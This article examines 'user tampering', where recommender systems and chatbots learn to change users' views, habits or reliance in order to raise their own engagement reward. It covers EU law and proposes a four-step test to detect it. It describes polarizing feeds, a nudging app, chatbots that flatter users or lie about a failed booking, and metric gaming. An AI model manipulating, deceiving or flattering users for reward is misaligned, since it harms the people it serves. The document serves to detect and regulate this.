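EU law can apply to such a system, although the AI Act does not fit it neatly. The Act's bans cover effects as well as objectives, and according to its recitals, which explain how to read the law, the company need not have intended to cause significant harm. But the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument about a technique that a system learned by itself, and a regulator would still have to prove the other conditions.

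That could be difficult even with a clear case of user tampering. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation polarized people by sending them ordinary articles in a particular order. None of the articles had to be deceptive, and it would be hard to identify a decision the reader could no longer make properly. A chatbot that lies about a failed booking is easier to call deceptive, but a missed flight may not count as significant harm.

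The Digital Services Act fits better because a platform must deal with serious risks from its recommender however they arise. A platform can breach these duties whether its feed narrows someone's viewing just by matching their recent clicks or has learned to do so over a longer horizon. Many American negligence claims don't require intent either, though the plaintiff must show that the company's carelessness caused the harm.

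For the November case, the Commission used TikTok's internal documents and data and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. An official said the investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm. This kind of evidence can show that a feed creates a risk and that the company failed to deal with it, but not that training rewarded the feed for changing people.

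To prove that, a regulator would need the company's records of how it trained the system and chose between versions, what the system showed people, and how similar people responded when shown something else. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission require very large platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommenders.

Some of the best evidence of how these systems change users may come from experiments that critics object to. TikTok's control group could help show what its safeguard did, even if the company should never have withheld the safeguard from those users. Rules that discouraged companies from keeping comparison groups or recording results would make harmful changes in users harder to prove.

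Outside researchers usually can't see those experiments, and they have had trouble getting even public data. The Commission's investigation of TikTok also covered researchers' access to public data, and the Commission adopted preliminary findings on that issue in October 2025 (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*).

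## How could a deployed system be tested for user tampering?

A company could test a system by checking whether it changes people, whether the changes last, and whether the system would choose differently if people's later responses didn't count toward its reward. The table sets out a four-step test. No public study appears to have combined the steps.

| Step | What the testers do | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
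| 1. Measure | Survey users about the states at risk and keep the answers out of training | Researchers do this in field experiments on social media |
| 2. Swap | Replace some of the live policy's choices with a baseline policy's, one at a time and in long blocks | Health trials randomize single choices, and platforms run some long comparisons |
| 3. Neutral period | Put everyone on the same policy and measure again | Google did this with ads |
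| 4. Twin | Train a copy that gets no credit for later responses, and compare its choices with the live policy's | A proposal, though simulations have compared long and short horizons |

### Measuring the person

Before seeing any results, the testers list the user states that the system might tamper with. For a news feed, these might be political views; for a notification system, the habit of checking the phone; and for a companion chatbot, loneliness and reliance on the bot. The testers then use surveys or tasks to measure these states before, during and after the test.

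Testers must keep the survey answers out of the training data and away from the people who choose between versions. If managers kept whichever version got the best survey results, the survey would become part of the metric, and a version could be chosen because it shifted people's answers.

Outside auditors face a related problem because a platform could manipulate a published safety metric without reducing users' exposure to harm. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) examines this kind of manipulation and cites a consultation by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which recommends collecting safety metrics while platforms test their recommenders. Keeping some survey questions unpublished could help guard against such manipulation.

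The list of states should be short. If a system changed nobody, testing ten independent states at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. A stricter level of 0.5% for each state would fix this, but the test would need about 1.7 times as many people.

### Swapping in a baseline policy

At random decision points, the software replaces the live policy's choice with one from a baseline policy, such as the newest post from an account the person follows. Comparing what happens after replaced and unreplaced choices shows the effect of a single choice, as in a micro-randomized trial.

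Swapping a single item can miss a change that takes several steps. Suppose an app changes its users by nudging them three days in a row, and the test replaces the nudge on day two with an ordinary item. The app starts again on day three, so the user changes after day five instead of day three. A survey at the end of the month would find the same change with or without the swap.

Some users should therefore get the baseline policy for a week, a month or three months without a break. Randomly swapping single choices would almost never produce such blocks. If the software swaps 10% of choices, only about one in ten million sequences of seven choices would consist entirely of swaps. The swaps would also interrupt the live policy, since only 4% of sequences of 30 choices would contain none, so another group should get the live policy without any swaps.

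Platforms already run a few experiments of this length. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected evidence from 15 online platforms and found that at least seven had tested single features for three months or more. Facebook tested a change to its notifications for over a year. These experiments mostly served business goals, such as keeping users active.

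### Putting everyone on the same policy

After the blocks end, every group gets the same neutral policy for a few weeks, and the testers measure the user states again. Any remaining difference should come from what people experienced earlier.

HeartSteps, a walking app, shows why it matters to measure habits after suggestions stop. Qian used steps in week six as a sign of habit, but the app was still sending random suggestions that week. Qian notes that the estimated effect of the earlier suggestions might have been different if the app had stopped sending them after week five.

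The neutral policy also cannot use anything the system learned about people during the test. It could, for example, show everyone the same fixed set of items. Measuring after one, four and twelve weeks would show whether any difference fades.

### Training a twin

The last step is to test for exploitation in Kasirzadeh and Evans' sense. No company can retrain its system in a world where recommendations don't change people, so it needs a substitute for the policy the system would learn there.

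A company could train a second policy on the same data as the live one, but give it credit only for the immediate response to each choice. The company could then run both policies on the same recorded situations and list the ones where they choose differently. This test requires no live users, so it can come before the other steps.

Random variation in training will cause some disagreement, so the company should train several copies of each policy. If copies of the live policy disagree with each other in 20% of situations and with the twins in 26%, the company should look for the cause of the extra six percentage points. The most suspicious cases are those where the live policy passes up an immediate click, as the nudging app does.

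A short-sighted twin is an imperfect substitute, however. It is not rewarded for trying unfamiliar items to learn what a new user likes, so its recommendations will differ even from those of a recommender that explores harmlessly. It may also send clickbait that a policy with a longer horizon would avoid.

A second twin could help separate these cases. It would keep the full horizon but train on simulated users whose tastes never change, so it would still have a reason to explore. Its choices would be informative only if the simulated users were realistic. Testers should not select versions of either twin for monthly engagement, because that would again give credit for later responses.

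Testers can also compare a chatbot's replies to two nearly identical users. Williams and colleagues did this with user descriptions that differed only in character traits. They warn that a test needs to cover the kinds of conversation used in training, and usually only the developer has that conversation data.

### Reading the results

| Difference after the neutral period | Live policy compared with the twins | Most likely explanation |
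|---|---|---|
| A lasting change that raises the metric | Gives up immediate reward on the choices that cause the change | User tampering |
| None | Differs no more than chance would explain | Ordinary good service |
| A lasting change | Differs no more than chance would explain | Change without an incentive from later rewards, which may still be harmful |
| None | Differs often | Harmless planning, or a change that the test missed |

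To confirm tampering, the testers could replace only the suspicious choices with the twin's. If the lasting change in the user and the later gain in the metric both disappear, the change probably produced the gain. Someone still has to judge whether the change was bad, since helping a user build a healthy habit could produce the same pattern.

A system that behaves like its short-sighted twin may still have an incentive to tamper with its users. Flattery can earn a thumbs-up immediately, so a chatbot and its twin might both learn to flatter people.

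### How many people would it take?

Suppose half of all users answer yes to a survey question, such as whether they find it hard to stop scrolling. The live policy raises the probability of a yes by 10 percentage points for 2% of users and has no effect on the rest. The overall share of yes answers rises only from 50% to 50.2%.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is about

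n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) / *d*² = 3.92 / *d*².

With *d* = 0.002, the test would need about 980,000 people per group. If the testers can identify the vulnerable 2% beforehand, *d* is 0.1 and they need only 392 vulnerable people per group. They would find that many among about 19,600 users, so two groups would require about 39,200.

Identifying vulnerable users helps even when it is imperfect. Suppose a screening questionnaire selects 4% of users, including all the vulnerable ones. Half of those selected are vulnerable, so the average shift across everyone selected is 5 points. Each group needs 1,568 selected users, which requires screening 39,200 users per group.

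A large platform can record clicks from a million people, but surveying that many is much harder. With 2,500 respondents per group, roughly the size of the experiment on X's feed, a test could reliably detect an average shift of about 4 points. A vulnerable 2% of users could not produce a shift that large, because even moving all of them from 50% to 100% would raise the average by only one point.

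The single swaps need fewer people because each person contributes many decisions. Lin and Qian give a formula for planning such trials when there are several options and a yes-or-no outcome. The formula doesn't reduce the numbers above, which are for a lasting state measured once per person.

### Users who affect one another

People in the baseline group may see posts by people in the other group, or talk to them. The groups can also affect each other through the training data, even if their members have no contact. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines an experiment on a recommender with millions of users. In some countries, the algorithm promoted recently published content. In the other countries, engagement with the promoted content was higher where viewing had overlapped more with the first group's.

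In a tampering test, such spillovers could make the groups more alike and hide a real effect. Training each policy only on its own group's data can address this. But less data makes recommendations worse, especially for the smaller group, which introduces another difference between the groups. Brennan and colleagues note that comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out can reduce this problem.

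Another remedy is to assign whole clusters of similar users, or whole countries, to one policy. This keeps more of the influence inside each group, but people in the same group tend to resemble each other, so the test usually needs more people.

Shared data can even make the worse algorithm look better. Suppose 50% of readers click on one article and 30% click on another. If an algorithm that never explores happens to get few clicks on the first article early on, it sticks with the second and loses about 200 clicks per 1,000 readers. If it shares data with an algorithm that does explore, it learns which article is better without losing clicks to exploration, and may then get more clicks than the algorithm that explores.

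*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that this reversal can happen and suggests a check. Companies often roll out a new algorithm gradually. If overall performance falls as more people get the algorithm that seems better, the comparison has probably favored the worse one. This matters if the company runs a twin on live users, because the twin could benefit from data the other policy collects.

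Some companies switch all users back and forth between policies instead of splitting them into two groups. This is a poor design for detecting tampering, because any lasting change in users would carry over into the next period.

### People who leave

A policy can raise average engagement by driving away the people who engage least. Suppose 50 users open an item with probability 0.6 and 50 with probability 0.2, so the average is 0.40. If half of the second group quits, the average among the remaining users rises to 0.47, although nobody's habits have changed. The expected number of opens for an item sent to all current users falls from 40 to 35.

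*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a streaming service that adds advertisements between streams. Average ad clicks rose by 0.32 in the first week, and the estimated long-term effect on users who stayed was close to zero. But so many users left that expected future clicks per user fell by 0.70.

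Testers should count everyone they assigned to the test and try to survey those who quit. Comparing each person's answers with the ones they gave before the test would help show whether people changed their minds or the mix of users changed. Short tests also tend to include too many heavy users, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, because people who rarely open an app may not open it during the test.

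### Changes that take months

Most online experiments last two weeks or less. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that an effect rarely reverses direction over a longer period. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

This evidence offers only limited reassurance about tampering, because it concerns engagement and other business outcomes. A policy that permanently changed people could produce a steady gain in engagement with no reversal.

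The exceptions are also hard to interpret. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Facebook saw a similar pattern over a year when it sent only relevant notifications. Both changes may have served people better, but the nudging app would also produce an early loss followed by a gain. Only a direct measure of the user state could distinguish between these explanations.

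Companies often predict long-term effects from short-term data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes doing this with a large collection of completed experiments. To test for tampering this way, a company would need a collection that included long experiments measuring the relevant user state, and few companies are likely to have many of those.

Such predictions can also fail when a new policy works differently from the old ones. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds engagement after seven days predicts engagement after 60, and then sends a notification every seven days. Seven-day engagement rises, but it no longer predicts 60-day engagement in the same way. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

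### A policy that keeps updating

The live policy may change during a three-month test. Testers could instead test a frozen copy that ranks new items but does not learn from new responses. The result would then clearly apply to that version, though perhaps not to later ones.

Alternatively, testers could let the policy keep learning under fixed rules, as health trials do. The test would then evaluate the whole learning process, including any tampering the policy learned during the test. This seems more useful for a system that updates every day, but the company would have to save every version so that the testers could trace a change to particular choices.

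### The ethics of the test

Kasirzadeh and Evans note that experiments on real users would raise ethical questions, and Williams and colleagues give ethics as one reason for using simulated users. But when a system is already live, the test reduces the baseline group's exposure to the suspected policy and gives the other group what it would have had anyway. This is much easier to defend than releasing a new policy that the company already suspects of harm.

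The baseline can be harmful too, since random recommendations might include upsetting videos. Every group should therefore keep the platform's existing safeguards.

Survey participants could agree to a study after learning that it compares versions of the feed and looks for effects on their mood, opinions or habits. They might answer differently if they knew exactly which change the researchers suspected, so an ethics board could allow the researchers to withhold that detail until the end, as long as people could leave at any time. But volunteers may be less vulnerable than other users, so the test could underestimate the harm.

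Exposure caps should limit how long anyone stays in a group that gets the policy suspected of tampering, as well as how many messages they get.

Stopping rules need special care when the harm falls on a minority. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated a trial with 2,000 participants and one safety check halfway through. When the treatment seriously harmed 10% of participants, a standard rule based on the average stopped the trial less than 20% of the time. On the same assumptions, the rule would stop the trial about 2% of the time if 2% of participants were harmed, and about 1% of the time if nobody were harmed.

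Adam and colleagues' alternative, CLASH, uses people's characteristics to estimate how likely each person is to be harmed, then gives those at greater risk more weight in the stopping rule. This can work only if the recorded characteristics help predict who is vulnerable. The researchers may still have to decide whether to stop the test for everyone or only for the group at risk.

Excluding vulnerable users from the experiment would leave them on the live system, where nobody would be checking for harm. A better option might be to include them but never give them more of the suspected policy than they would otherwise get. An independent board could follow their results separately and move them all to the baseline if harm appeared. The list of vulnerable users should also stay out of the training data, since a system could use it to target them.
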